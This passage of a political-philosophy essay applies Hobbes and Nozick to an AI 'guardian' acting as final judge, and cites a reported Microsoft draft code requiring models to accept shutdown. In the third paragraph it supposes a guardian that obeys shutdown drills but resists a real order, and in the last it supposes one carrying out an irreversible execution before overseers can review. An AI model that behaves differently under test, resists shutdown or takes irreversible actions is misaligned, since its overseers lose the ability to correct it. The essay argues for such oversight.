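Hobbes was right that a dispute can't end without a last ruling, but that doesn't mean one party must give the last ruling in every dispute or keep that position permanently. In 1793 the Supreme Court ruled that a citizen of one state could sue another state. Nobody could appeal, but by 1795 the states had ratified a constitutional amendment that reversed the rule. Congress can remove judges, judges can strike down laws Congress enacts, and voters can replace Congress. Hobbes imagined judges ranked one above another, but these institutions check each other in a circle, so none of them has to rank highest.

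A follower of Hobbes would point out that the circle holds only as long as the people with weapons respect it, and that a constitution can't enforce itself. But when many people hold the weapons, anyone who wants to break the circle has to win over a lot of them. A guardian with all the effective force would have nobody to win over, so Hobbes's argument applies to it far better than to the Supreme Court.

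The guardian would have to accept replacement to be a final judge that people can replace. Microsoft's draft code for its own AI models, published in September 2026, includes a similar requirement. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. A guardian that followed such a code could make the final ruling in Ben's case, and people could still replace it afterward.

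A guardian trained on the code might still comply with a shutdown drill but resist a real order. And if only the company that built the guardian can shut it down, the company takes the dominant agency's place and Ana is no better off. She would be better protected if a court and an elected legislature could each order a shutdown without the company's agreement.

Even a guardian that people can replace at any time may do harm that they can't undo. If it executes Ben within an hour of convicting him, its overseers can protect only later defendants. They would need time to examine a verdict before the guardian carries out an irreversible punishment, the same delay that Nozick wanted to impose on Ana.
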